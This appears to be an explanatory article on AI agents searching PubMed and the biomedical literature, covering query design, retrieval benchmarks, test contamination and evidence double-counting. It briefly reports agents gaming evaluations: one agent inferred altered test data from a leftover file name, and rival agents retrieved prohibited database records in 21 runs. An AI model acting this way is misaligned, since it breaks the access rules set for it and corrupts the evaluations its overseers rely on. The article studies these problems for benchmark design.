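The short query also finds papers that use different words for the same thing. NLM maintains a list of standard subject terms called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) and typically attaches ten to twelve of them to an indexed article. When a word in a query matches a heading or one of its listed synonyms, PubMed searches for both the heading and the word, so a search for "odontalgia" also finds records about toothache. The headings form a hierarchy, and a search for a broad heading automatically includes the narrower ones beneath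 it.

This translation does not cover everything. Genes often have several symbols, and the protein a gene encodes may have yet another name. An agent can add the alternatives itself:

`(gene A OR older name OR protein name) AND kinase inhibitors`

The agent can also turn off the translation by accident if it adds quotation marks or asterisks, which language models may do because they make a query look precise. In NLM's example, `heart attack*` finds words beginning with "attack" but no longer connects the phrase to the heading Myocardial Infarction. The translation rules also change, so a group that wants to repeat a search should save the translated query as well as the original. In December 2024, for example, the NLM Technical Bulletin announced a change in how PubMed handles terms for the actions of drugs.

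Misspellings are a bigger risk for an agent than for a person using the website, because the website corrects spelling and ESearch does not. A program has to request suggestions from a separate E-utility called ESpell. Even ESpell may not help with gene symbols, many of which contain numbers or have fewer than five characters. When NLM introduced spelling suggestions on the website in 2004, they did not cover such terms. A wrong character could also turn one gene's symbol into another's, and the search would then return real papers about the wrong gene.

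### Order and cut-off

By default, ESearch returns only the first 20 identification numbers. A sample response from NCBI contains 20 numbers for a query that matches 255,147 records. A program can raise the limit to 10,000, but few agents could make use of that many abstracts. At 250 words each, even 20 abstracts add 5,000 words to the context.

The order of the results therefore matters a lot. The PubMed website sorts by "Best Match" unless the user changes the setting. Best Match first scores each matching record by how many of the search terms it contains and where they appear, with a small bonus for recent papers. A machine-learning model, which NLM trained on records of past searches, then reorders the top results using more than 150 signals.

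A program can request the same order by setting the sort option to `relevance`. NCBI warns that ESearch's default order may differ from the website's, so a connector's designers should set the order explicitly. If the newest papers come first, the most important study of gene A could appear 30th only because it is ten years old.

Better ranking can't repair the sentence query, because PubMed ranks only the records that match.

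### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search worked. *Precision* is the share of the returned records that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant records that the search returned. Suppose PubMed holds six papers that bear on gene A and kinase inhibitors, and the short query returns these five records:

| Rank | Record | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gene A activity in cells treated with a kinase inhibitor | Yes |
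| 2 | Review of kinase inhibitors that mentions gene A in passing | No |
| 3 | Gene A activity in patients' tumours before and after treatment | Yes |
| 4 | Laboratory method tried out on gene A and, separately, on a kinase inhibitor | No |
| 5 | Response to kinase inhibitors in mice without gene A | Yes |

Three of the five records are relevant, so precision is 60%. The search found three of the six relevant papers, so recall is 50%. One of the missed papers uses an older name for gene A. Another names a single drug instead of the class and is too new to have subject headings. The last mentions gene A only in its full text.

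If the connector had passed on only the first two records, precision would have been 1/2 and recall 1/6. Suppose the agent instead adds the gene's older name and individual drug names to the query, and the search returns 12 records, five of them relevant. Recall rises to 5/6 (83%) and precision falls to 5/12 (42%).

For the tumour group, the wider search is probably better. Irrelevant abstracts take up space and may distract the model, but the agent can recognise and discard them, whereas it can't tell from the results that it has missed a paper. The risk from missed papers is greatest when the agent claims that no earlier study exists, since that claim depends entirely on recall. In a real search, nobody knows how many relevant papers exist, so researchers measure recall on test questions for which they already know the relevant papers.

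An agent can use one relevant result to find others. PubMed has a ready-made list of similar articles for each record, which it compiles by comparing the words in titles, abstracts and subject headings. The agent could start from the study of patients' tumours and find the paper that uses the older gene name, even though that paper doesn't match the original query.

### What the agent can read

PubMed searches the record of a paper, not its full text. If an article was published without an abstract, NLM doesn't write one, and most records for articles from before 1975 have no abstract. A record may also link to a retraction notice.

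To search full texts, an agent can send its query to PubMed Central, which has its own ESearch service. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Updates to PMC's ESearch and EPost E-utilities APIs Coming in Early February* (2026) announced that this service would start returning the same results as the archive's website. This search could find the paper that mentions gene A only in its full text, if the archive has it. If a paper is behind a paywall, a researcher in the group may be able to open it through a university subscription and save it in the working folder.

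PubMed also covers only some preprints. Since June 2020, PubMed Central has included preprints that report research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and PubMed lists them. To find others, the agent needs another source, such as the connector for the preprint server bioRxiv.

New papers appear in PubMed before NLM has assigned their subject headings, and some never receive any. A query restricted to headings misses these papers, and filters for species or article type may miss them too. Searches using ordinary words can still find them. NLM sometimes plans the delay. *PubMed 2026 Baseline Release Scheduled* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) announced a pause in adding fully indexed records in the last week of January, while publishers' records and those still in process would continue to arrive.

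NCBI also limits how fast a program can search. Without a key (a code linked to a free account), one network address can send three requests a second. With a key, the standard limit is ten. NCBI returns an error message for requests above the limit and may block an address that violates its rules. An agent that writes a loop to search for all 214 genes could easily exceed the limit. If its code records each error as "no papers found", the final table will show false gaps in the literature.

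### Searching by meaning

Keyword search matches words, so the searcher has to guess which ones a paper uses. The main alternative compares meanings. A program cuts papers into passages, and a language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The program converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

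The sentence that failed in PubMed would be a good query here. An abstract about "sensitivity" to a drug could match a question about "response", and including the word "anyone" would do little harm to the results.

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and several universities, describes the drawbacks of searching with embeddings. The system needs its own copy of the literature in numerical form, which takes up roughly 744 GB for OpenScholar, a research assistant that covers about 45 million papers. Embeddings also lose the separate fields for genes, organisms and chemicals that a keyword query can target. Finally, users can't inspect matches as easily. If a keyword search misses a paper, the tumour group can read the query and see which word was responsible, but they couldn't find the reason by reading the several hundred numbers in an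 embedding.

A keyword search can also return no results. Unless its designers set a minimum similarity, a search for the nearest passages returns something even if no paper addresses the question, and the model then has to identify the results as unhelpful.

NLM is also interested in meaning-based search. In September 2026, its Technical Bulletin announced a competition called the Semantic Precision for AI Retrieval of Knowledge Challenges.

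### EMBL AI Librarian

EMBL AI Librarian accepts a question in ordinary language but uses keyword search to answer it. It works on top of Europe PMC, a free search engine that holds 40.7 million PubMed abstracts, 11.9 million full-text articles and 1.2 million preprint records. The agent sends one question, and the system handles it in three stages:

1. A language model writes up to seven keyword queries with different synonyms and fields. A program checks their syntax and drops any that are malformed.
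2. Europe PMC runs the queries and returns up to 50 papers for each, or 350 in total before duplicates are removed. The system splits the available full texts into paragraphs and ranks these against the original question with BM25, a standard formula that scores text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Each full-text paper contributes 16 paragraphs, including its abstract. Other papers contribute only the abstract.
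3. The language model reads the selected text, in which every sentence has a number, and lists the numbers of the relevant sentences. The system returns those sentences with the details of each paper and the query that found it.

The second and third stages address the trade-off between recall and precision. Seven queries retrieve a broad set of results, and the model then discards most of them. Because the model returns numbers instead of rewriting the text, the agent receives the paper's own sentences.

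The researchers tested whether agents gave better answers with this system than with other kinds of search. In these comparisons, the model stayed the same:

| Test | Other search | Result | With Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation F1, biomedicine | BM25 on OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 73.8 |
| Citation F1, neuroscience | BM25 on OpenScholar's papers | 68.5 | 79.4 |
| Agreement with experts, simple agent | PubMed and Semantic Scholar | 0.51 | 0.66 |
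| Agreement with experts, ProClaim agent | PubMed and Semantic Scholar | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Questions that need the full text | Web search | 70.3% | 78.9% |

Citation F1 combines precision and recall for the references in a written summary. Precision is the share of cited sources that are relevant and needed, and recall is the share of statements needing a source that have a suitable one. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either measure is low. For the five search results about gene A, it would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

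*EMBL AI Librarian* reports beating published systems by more than 16 points in Citation F1. Much of that gain comes from a larger language model, since the same model with plain BM25 already beat OpenScholar's best version by 11.1 points in biomedicine and 5.4 in neuroscience. Changing the search added 6.8 and 10.9 points, but part of that comes from using a different collection of papers. The Citation F1 tests also didn't pair the same model with meaning-based search, so they can't show whether keyword or meaning-based search finds more. *EMBL AI Librarian* relies on earlier studies for the view that keyword search can match meaning-based search when a capable model writes the queries.

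The expert-agreement tests used 419 claims about interactions between proteins and other molecules, and the agents had to decide whether the literature supported each one. The small gain for ProClaim, an existing system for checking claims, may not come entirely from the search, because the researchers also had to change other parts of the system. The tests included OpenScholar, which searches by meaning and ran on the same model as the other agents. Its agreement with the experts was 0.43, lower than either of the other agents reached with any search. But OpenScholar is a different agent with its own collection of papers, so its low score may not be due to the kind of search.

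The last row in the table covers 91 narrow questions whose answers aren't in the abstract. GPT-5.4 answered about 16 correctly with no search, 64 with web search and 72 with Librarian. Both kinds of search helped a lot, but Librarian led web search by only eight questions. The researchers kept only questions whose source paper was available in full in Europe PMC, so a user whose papers are often behind paywalls should expect a smaller benefit.

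Librarian did not help GPT-5.4 with questions that amount to looking up an entry in a biological database, for which papers are a poor substitute. Accuracy on these questions went from 37.5% to 36.2% with Librarian, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions.

The system ignores figures and supplementary files, so it would miss gene A if a paper listed it only in a supplementary spreadsheet. It also searches only once per question. If the first papers showed that gene A acts through another gene, the tumour group's agent would have to notice this and send a second question about the other gene.

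## Whether literature access makes conclusions more accurate

The tests of EMBL AI Librarian mostly compared one kind of search with another. To learn whether an agent should search at all, researchers have to run the same model on the same questions with and without a search tool. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* comes closest to doing this with PubMed.

### One hundred claims in four conditions

The experiment used 100 claims from SciFact, a public collection in which experts wrote biomedical claims and linked each one to particular abstracts. For 64 of the claims, the linked abstracts support or contradict the claim. For the other 36 they don't settle it, and the correct answer is "not enough information". Two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judged every claim in four conditions:

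- **No access:** the model answered from trained-in knowledge.
- **One fixed query:** a program sent PubMed the words of the claim, without stopwords, and gave the model the top five abstracts. If nothing matched all the words, the program searched again for records with any of them.
- **Self-written queries:** the model wrote its own PubMed queries and received up to five abstracts for each.
- **Right abstracts supplied:** the model received the abstracts that SciFact links to the claim.

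| Condition | Recall | Accuracy, Gemini 3.1 | Accuracy, Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | – | 55% | 59% |
| One fixed query | 6% | 53% | 49% |
| Self-written queries | 19–20% | 62% | 62% |
| Right abstracts supplied | – | 86% | 79% |

Recall here is the share of the 64 claims with evidence for which the search returned at least one linked abstract. The fixed query did badly because PubMed joins terms with AND, so a query with many terms, such as a full sentence, matches few abstracts. The models wrote short queries, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and found a linked abstract three times as often. Their prompt helped by explaining how PubMed joins terms and recommending two to six key terms.

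None of the accuracy differences among the first three conditions is statistically significant. With its own queries, Gemini 3.1 got 13 claims right that it had got wrong without access, but got 6 wrong that it had got right without access. For Gemini 3.5, the numbers were 11 and 8. If searching made no difference, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about 17% and 65% of the time, respectively. The higher accuracy with supplied abstracts is the only difference too large to attribute to chance.

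### Where the extra correct answers came from

The published percentages are enough to work out how many claims of each kind the models got right. Each cell lists Gemini 3.1 first, then Gemini 3.5.

| Condition | Claims with evidence (of 64) | Unsettled claims (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 53 and 53 | 2 and 6 |
| One fixed query | 27 and 20 | 26 and 29 |
| Self-written queries | 50 and 47 | 12 and 15 |
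| Right abstracts supplied | 58 and 48 | 28 and 31 |

Without access, the models answered "not enough information" for only 4 and 9 of the 100 claims, so they got nearly all the unsettled ones wrong. They were right about 53 of the 64 claims with evidence. Doing their own searches helped the models only on the unsettled claims, where they gained 10 and 9 correct answers. On the claims with evidence they lost 3 and 6, though losses that small could easily be chance.

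That is still useful to a research group. If the literature doesn't settle whether gene A predicts a response, the tumour group would want to know, and an agent that couldn't search the literature would probably give a firm answer anyway.

The fixed query had the opposite problem, with the models abstaining on 59 and 70 claims. Abstentions account for 33 of Gemini 3.1's 37 errors on claims with evidence. Most of the abstracts were irrelevant, and the prompt told the model to base its verdict only on them. The prompt for self-written queries did not include this instruction, so the two conditions differ in more than the wording of the query.

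*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because the supplied abstracts beat the self-written queries by 24 points for Gemini 3.1 and 17 for Gemini 3.5. The breakdown by claim type weakens that conclusion. For each model, 16 points of the gap come from the unsettled claims, for which there is no right paper to find. SciFact's label means only that the linked abstracts don't settle the claim. A model that reads only those abstracts can see this, while one that searches all of PubMed may find a newer paper that settles the claim and lose a point for using it. On the claims with evidence, the supplied abstracts added 8 correct answers for Gemini 3.1 and just 1 for Gemini 3.5.

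### What better recall would buy

For claims that have evidence, a simple formula shows how much an agent gains from finding the right paper more often:

`P(correct) = r·h + (1 − r)·m`

Here *r* is recall, *h* is the agents' accuracy when they find the right paper, and *m* is their accuracy when they miss it. With self-written queries, *r* was about 0.20. The agents were right 75% of the time when they saw no linked abstract, so *m* is 0.75. In those cases, they may have found other relevant papers or relied on their training.

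The agents found a linked abstract for only 12 and 13 claims, too few to estimate *h* reliably. For illustration, *h* can be set to 0.90, because Gemini 3.1 got 58 of 64 right when given the correct abstracts. The agent's accuracy would then be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 78%.

If recall tripled to 60%, accuracy would rise to 84%. Each 10-point increase in recall adds only 1.5 points of accuracy, because the gain is the added recall multiplied by the difference between *h* and *m*. For Gemini 3.5, that difference may be zero. It got 48 of 64 right with the correct abstracts, which is also 75%, so by that figure better recall would not improve its accuracy.

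The return is much larger when the model knows little about the subject. SciFact came out in 2020, so recent models have had plenty of opportunity to learn about its claims in training. A gene that appears in only a few papers would probably have a lower *m*. The last column below assumes 0.40, purely as an example:

| Recall | Accuracy if m = 0.75 | Accuracy if m = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 76% | 43% |
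| 20% | 78% | 50% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

If gene A is well studied, the tumour group's agent may do nearly as well from memory as with a literature search, but if the gene is obscure, whether the reported claim is right could depend on the quality of the search.

The formula treats *m* as fixed, but a poor search can lower it. With the fixed query, the models were right about all 4 claims for which they received a linked abstract, but only about 38% and 27% of the other 60. Without any access, they had been right about 83% of the claims with evidence. The models were less accurate when they received irrelevant abstracts and were told to use nothing else than when they had no search.

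The measured recall also understates what the agents found, because it counts only the papers SciFact lists, and PubMed may hold others just as good.

The agents averaged 1.42 and 1.70 searches per claim, out of the four allowed, and used all four for only 3% and 6% of claims. Requiring them to search more before answering might raise recall with little extra effort, but nobody has tested this on these claims.

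### Questions ahead of the literature

No paper explains how the tumour group's unpublished drug works, so the agent has to infer it from what researchers already know. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of inference. They collected abstracts of biomedical papers from December 2025 and January 2026 and had a language model turn each into a question and a reference answer, which produced 8,022 pairs. Typical questions are about how a molecule produces a particular effect. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it matched the reference.

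Some of the tested systems could search PubMed, but only for papers published before the test period. For the December questions, the tool returned only papers dated before 30 November 2025. An agent could therefore read the background to a discovery but not the paper that reported it.

GPT-5 Mini did not score significantly better with this tool than without it. Yang and colleagues think this is because the papers mostly repeated information the model already had.

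Two more elaborate agents did score higher with the same model and the same tool. One alternated between reasoning and searching until it had an answer. The other divided the work among separate roles for planning, searching, reasoning, writing and criticism. The two agents scored about the same. An agent may get more from the literature when it can search, read and think again. But the extra reasoning may have helped on its own, and the comparison did not include these agents without PubMed.

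The choice of model also mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 with no tools outscored both agents built on GPT-5 Mini. When Yang and colleagues ran the agents with stronger models on a sample of 1,000 questions, the agents again did better than the models alone.

Background reading may not be enough, as the wrong answers suggest. One question asked how the compound brusatol slows gastric cancer. The new finding was that brusatol binds to the enzyme P4HA2 and triggers its breakdown, which disrupts a process the cancer cells depend on. The model proposed five familiar mechanisms, starting with a well-known antioxidant pathway, and none was right. A search of earlier papers could easily have made these answers look better supported. The tumour group's agent would have the same problem if most papers on related drugs discuss pathway B.

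Having literature access does not ensure that an agent uses it. In another case, an agent that could have searched relied on reasoning instead and gave a confident but wrong account of how a fish protein affects immunity.

The strict grading may hide some successes. One model's answer about how melatonin reduces inflammation in certain brain cells included two molecules from the reference answer, NF-κB and SIRT1. Yang and colleagues still list it as a failure because it gives general textbook mechanisms instead of the paper's particular findings. A plausible mechanism that the paper didn't examine would also lose points, even if a later experiment confirmed it.

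### Real data with the databases open

Unlike the questions so far, the 99 problems in Anthropic's BioMysteryBench come with real biological data to analyse. Each asks about a fact that has been removed from the files. For example, the agent may have to work out which gene researchers switched off in some samples, using counts of RNA copies like those of the tumour group. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), the answers come from known facts about the samples, such as a laboratory test that identified a patient's virus, so they don't depend on one scientist's interpretation.

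Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 problems. Of these, 76 were solved by at least one expert and 23 by none. Claude worked in a container with standard software and could install more. It could also download material from databases such as NCBI and Ensembl, including reference genomes, the standard sequences that researchers compare their samples against.

Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in Anthropic's own tests, solved 30% of the 23 problems that had defeated the experts. Some successes on these problems were unreliable. Each model tried every problem five times, and among the problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, the share it solved only once or twice rose from 9% in the easier set to 44% in the harder one, while the share it solved at least four times fell from 86% to 44%. The figures for the harder set are rough because they appear to rest on just nine problems,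 with four in each of these groups. Even so, a user who gets a correct answer to a hard problem on one run might well get a different answer on the next.

This analysis comes from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic asked to examine the earlier models' results. Anthropic staff judged that the model's account held up.

Much of Opus 4.6's success on the harder problems came from knowledge from its training. Where a human expert would have had to combine several databases or run a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), the model often used what it already knew about molecules and mechanisms along with its own analysis of the files. Anthropic also reports that this knowledge misled Claude on one of the easier problems. An agent restricted to local files faces the same risk. A search might have corrected the mistake or reinforced it, but the tests included no comparison that would show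 which.

Scores have risen since then. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an outside evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.11%, and GPT-6 Astra has 79.26%. Most failures were confident wrong answers rather than statements of uncertainty. The leaderboard doesn't separate easier problems from harder ones. It also seems to cover fewer problems, since Astra's score and 56 failed attempts together imply 90 problems with three attempts each.

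Astra scored 79.26% on BioMysteryBench with outside access and 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro in an isolated workspace. These results don't show how much of the gap is due to network access, because GeneBench-Pro uses simulated data, while BioMysteryBench asks for hidden facts about real samples.

Running BioMysteryBench again with the network off would also not be enough to show whether literature access improves accuracy. Most of what an analysis agent downloads in such a test is data rather than published conclusions. Without the network, the agent would lose reference genomes and software packages as well as any papers it could reach, and some problems might become impossible for reasons unrelated to the literature.

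Even scores on the same benchmark may come from runs with different access rules. Vals AI lets agents reach only package sources and the biological databases that the problems require. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which used some of the same problems to test different system prompts, gave agents network access and then scanned their commands for search-engine queries and dataset accession numbers. It disqualified any run that tried to look up the original datasets, which the benchmark forbids. It also used its own scoring rules and warns that its results aren't comparable with published ones.

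*BixBench3* (2026), another test of data analysis, gives agents more access than local files alone but doesn't let them browse freely. To reach anything outside the approved web addresses, an agent must submit the exact address with a short justification. The system routinely approves requests for a tool's source code, its documentation and standard reference data. A manual for a statistical package may help the agent as much as a research paper would.

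### Removing the search tools

*AgentHop* (2026) ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes, on agents that answer questions about scientific papers and the citations between them. In one condition, the model had no tools. In another, it could read papers and follow their references but could not search by keyword. In the last, it had all the tools.

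| Model | No tools | Reading and references | Keyword search added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

Access to papers added 33 to 38 points in total, and keyword search accounted for only 3 to 10 of them. A large benefit is expected because these questions are about the literature itself, and questions built from chains of citations favour an agent that follows references. The result may still be useful to the tumour group. If someone there already knows one good paper on gene A, the agent could start from that paper's references instead of guessing at keywords.

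*LABBench2* (2026), a broad test of biology research tasks, also found that tools help most with finding information in papers, patents or trial records. Questions that depend on figures, supplementary files or entries in specialist databases remained difficult even with tools. The agents got better at locating the right source but often couldn't extract the answer from it.

*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but it is a misleading measure of what literature adds. The agent in the study searches a local library of about 12 million academic records and works entirely offline, so literature access doesn't always require an internet connection. Removing the agent's retrieval tools lowered its score on SciFact from 88.94 to 15.12 and its score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 77.53 to 11.05.

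The small Gemini models got 55% and 59% on SciFact claims with no tools. The scoring differs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but missing papers alone can't easily explain the agent's score of 15. Zheng and colleagues had trained the agent to work through its tools, and the same base model without that training scored only 14.42 even with every tool available. The trained agent's score fell mainly because it depended on tools it no longer had. Removing literature search from an agent designed around it may give worse results than using a simpler agent that never had it.

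*HeartAgent* (2026) is closer to the tumour group's situation, because its agent has to combine a patient's record with outside medical knowledge. The system suggests cardiology diagnoses using past cases, a curated knowledge base and websites. Its answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three suggestions.

Without the websites, accuracy on hospital cases fell from 60.0% to 57.6% with one underlying model, from 57.5% to 55.7% with another, and from 58.9% to 56.7% with a third. Only the first drop was statistically significant. *HeartAgent* reports the average drop as 3.6%, a relative figure equivalent to about two percentage points. Removing the curated knowledge base lowered accuracy by 9.5% on the same measure. The quality of the agent's explanations fell more than accuracy in both cases, by 8.9% without the websites and 18.4% without the knowledge base.

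In this system, a selected collection helped more than the web. That is mildly encouraging for a group that wants to restrict its agent to local files, because it can add a few well-chosen papers before the analysis begins. But the result may not apply to such a group, because a medical knowledge base is much larger than a handful of papers, and cardiology has established guidelines that a new cancer drug lacks.

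*PACE* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison in mathematics, which changed only the access to published work and kept the agent, model settings and problems the same. The agent did better on all three measures of proof-writing with a frozen collection of abstracts than with no web access. Proofs involve no data files, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent has to weigh papers against measurements.

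### No direct test of combined claims

None of these experiments isolates the effect of literature access on combined claims, which an agent draws from both its own analysis and published work. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* and *AgentHop* tested reported claims, and BioMysteryBench didn't vary access. HeartAgent's diagnoses combine two kinds of information, but the agent reads a patient record rather than running a statistical analysis.

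Some systems are designed to make claims that combine local data with the literature, but their developers did not test that part. Peasley (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Agent-Based Systems for Scientific Data Analysis*, describes an agent called LITURAt that answers a question twice, once from a local dataset and once from five PubMed abstracts, and then writes a report comparing the answers. In principle, this would show a user when a local result conflicts with earlier studies.

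The accuracy test covered only the local half, using data from a psychiatric study. GPT-4 graded 171 of 213 answers (80.3%) as correct. Peasley found no established standard for judging the literature half, so neither that half nor the comparison received an accuracy score.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, did much the same with a more ambitious system. It has separate agents for literature search and data analysis, and it revises a hypothesis as both return results. They benchmarked only the data-analysis agent, which answered 48.8% of the questions correctly on BixBench, an earlier version of the test mentioned above. They explain that most existing benchmarks focus on data analysis rather than integrated research.

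Testing whether literature access makes conclusions more accurate is difficult because graders need to know the correct conclusions. They can check a computed claim by running correct code, and a reported claim by reading the paper. But to grade a statement about how the tumour group's drug works, they would have to know how it really works. Researchers could use simulated data, as in GeneBench-Pro, so that the correct answer is known, but they would also have to supply papers that fit the simulation. They could instead use real studies whose results came out after the model was trained, and block any paper published since then. With either approach, the same agent would analyse each dataset with and without a search tool, and graders would score its calculations separately from its conclusions.

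*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests the effect of access to data rather than literature, by comparing what models conclude about recent biomedical studies with and without the data. Given the data, each model corrected between 69% and 84% of its earlier errors and reversed few of its correct conclusions.

A preliminary step showed the need for such correction. GPT-6 Sol guessed the results of shortlisted papers from the research question alone, and predicted a significant effect for 80% of them, including 63 of the 104 that had found none. An agent asked whether pathway B explains the responders may also start out expecting a yes. The counts in the folder can correct that expectation if the agent bases its conclusion on them. No experiment has yet measured whether reading abstracts about pathway B first makes the agent more or less likely to do so.

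## When the literature already contains the answer

The purpose of a literature search is normally to find published answers. But when somebody is testing how well an agent analyses data, an agent that finds the published result can get full marks without analysing anything. In real research, an agent may analyse the data correctly, find a paper that agrees, and treat the paper as independent support even though it describes the same patients.

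### Test answers that an agent can look up

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds a test's questions or answers while searching, which inflates its result. Data analysis tests are vulnerable because many use published studies. *BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025) contains 1,029 hypotheses about cancer datasets, which an agent must judge true, false or impossible to test with the tables provided. The hypotheses come from the PubMed abstracts of the papers behind the datasets. The study's own agents worked by writing code, but an agent with a PubMed connector could look for the abstract and copy its conclusion.

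Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the effect on six sets of medical questions. These are mostly exam-style questions with no data files, so the results apply more directly to reported claims than to computed ones. The researchers distinguish three grades of contamination:

| Grade | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
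|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result that points to the test or to a site that hosts such tests | Matching web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | The wording of the question or its source passage, without the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its correct answer | Asking another language model to compare the page with the question and answer |

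The address check is crude. It flags any result from GitHub, for example, and any address containing a word such as "quiz" or "test". The check for leaked answers is more reliable. On part of one benchmark, it found 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that searches the web and reads pages before answering. The table shows its scores with search off and on. The last two columns combine subgroups that Wang and colleagues report separately.

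| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 | 97% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 | 98% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 | 74% |
| HLE-149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 | 100% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 | 89% |

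On MedXpertQA, the agent found the answer to 23 questions and still got six of them wrong. This contradicts the claim in the study's introduction that accuracy after a leak is over 95% regardless of task difficulty. Some websites list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead the agent at first.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores on HLE-149, a set of difficult biology and chemistry questions, by up to 4%. They don't explain the calculation, but the figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where it encountered no suspicious web address. Search raised the overall score by 9.4 points, so contamination would account for more than two fifths of the gain.

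That is probably too much, because the questions that led to suspicious addresses may have been easier or harder than the rest. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on them. If a stricter estimate leaves out only the questions with a leaked answer, the score drops by about 1.5 points on HLE-149 and about 2.5 on MedMCQA, and the other four scores change by less than half a point. Undetected leaks would make these differences somewhat larger. Even so, most of the benefit of search on these tests seems to have come from ordinary reading.

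A high leak rate can come with only a small gain in score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Limiting the agent to research databases does not remove the problem either, because leakage depends on whether the agent can search the collection the test came from. Valyu, an agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles, and it found leaked answers to 65 of them, though the main text gives 78%.

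Contamination matters to the tumour group when the group chooses an agent. No paper contains the results for the group's unpublished drug, so a score that depends on finding published answers would overstate how well the agent will do on the group's data.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

One remedy is to limit searches by date. *AUTOCT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts clinical trial outcomes. For each trial, its search tool returns only PubMed articles public before the trial began, because later articles may report the trial's own results. It also excludes the records of trials that began later.

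The rule for trial records leaves a gap, because a trial that began earlier may have reported its results much later. The date limit also does not exclude outcomes the model learned in training.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, combined several protections. They tested ClinGeX, their agent for interpreting patients' genetic variants, against five other systems on 223 cases. The correct answers came from records that curators of five expert databases had released or substantially updated after October 2025, later than the models' training data. The researchers prohibited direct access to those databases and had a language model check the complete record of every run for case-specific information that the agent had obtained from them, directly or through another site.

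The article reports that no run retrieved such information, but its supplement lists 21 that did. All 21 were among the 1,115 runs by ClinGeX's five rivals. The leaks could only have helped the rivals, so they don't explain why ClinGeX agreed with the experts in 71.7% of cases and the best rival in 45.7%. They do show that a prohibition alone may fail and that someone has to inspect the search record afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that many commercial agents make this impossible because they provide a summary and a list of addresses but not the searches.

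The dates in this study protect against a model's prior exposure to the experts' verdicts, but not to the evidence behind them. One case relies on a 2019 paper about a gene linked to hearing loss, which may well have been in a model's training data. In a separate part of the study, which used published reports of cancer patients, Zheng and colleagues removed or reworded minor clinical details so that an AI system could not easily find the original report.

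Local files can give away an answer even when an agent has no network access. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) altered some data files to see whether agents would notice. During development, one agent found an old file name inside a compressed file and used it to work out what they had changed.

### Counting the same patients twice

Suppose the tumour group adds a public dataset from patients who took a related kinase inhibitor, to have more tumours to compare. The group asks whether high gene A activity predicts a response to this class of drug.

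Before looking at any evidence, the group gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1:4. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which states how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

`final odds = prior odds × factor for the data × factor for the paper`

The agent's analysis of the folder multiplies the odds by 6, bringing them to 6:4, a probability of 60%. The agent then searches PubMed and finds a paper reporting that gene A predicts a response. This evidence multiplies the odds by 5, bringing them to 30:4, or 88%.

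The multiplication is valid only if the paper's evidence is independent of the data in the folder. If the paper is the original report on the public dataset, its patients are already in the analysis, so its factor is 1 and the correct figure is still 60%. The paper could add evidence if it reported other measurements, such as laboratory experiments, but not by repeating the same comparison on the same patients.

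Overlap can also be partial. If half of the paper's patients are new and each patient contributes about equally, the factor is roughly the square root of 5, or 2.2, and the probability is 77%.

Repetition within the literature has the same effect. The agent might find the paper, a review that summarises it and a database entry that cites it. If it counted each as a separate study, the odds would be 750:4, a probability above 99%, although there is only one study.

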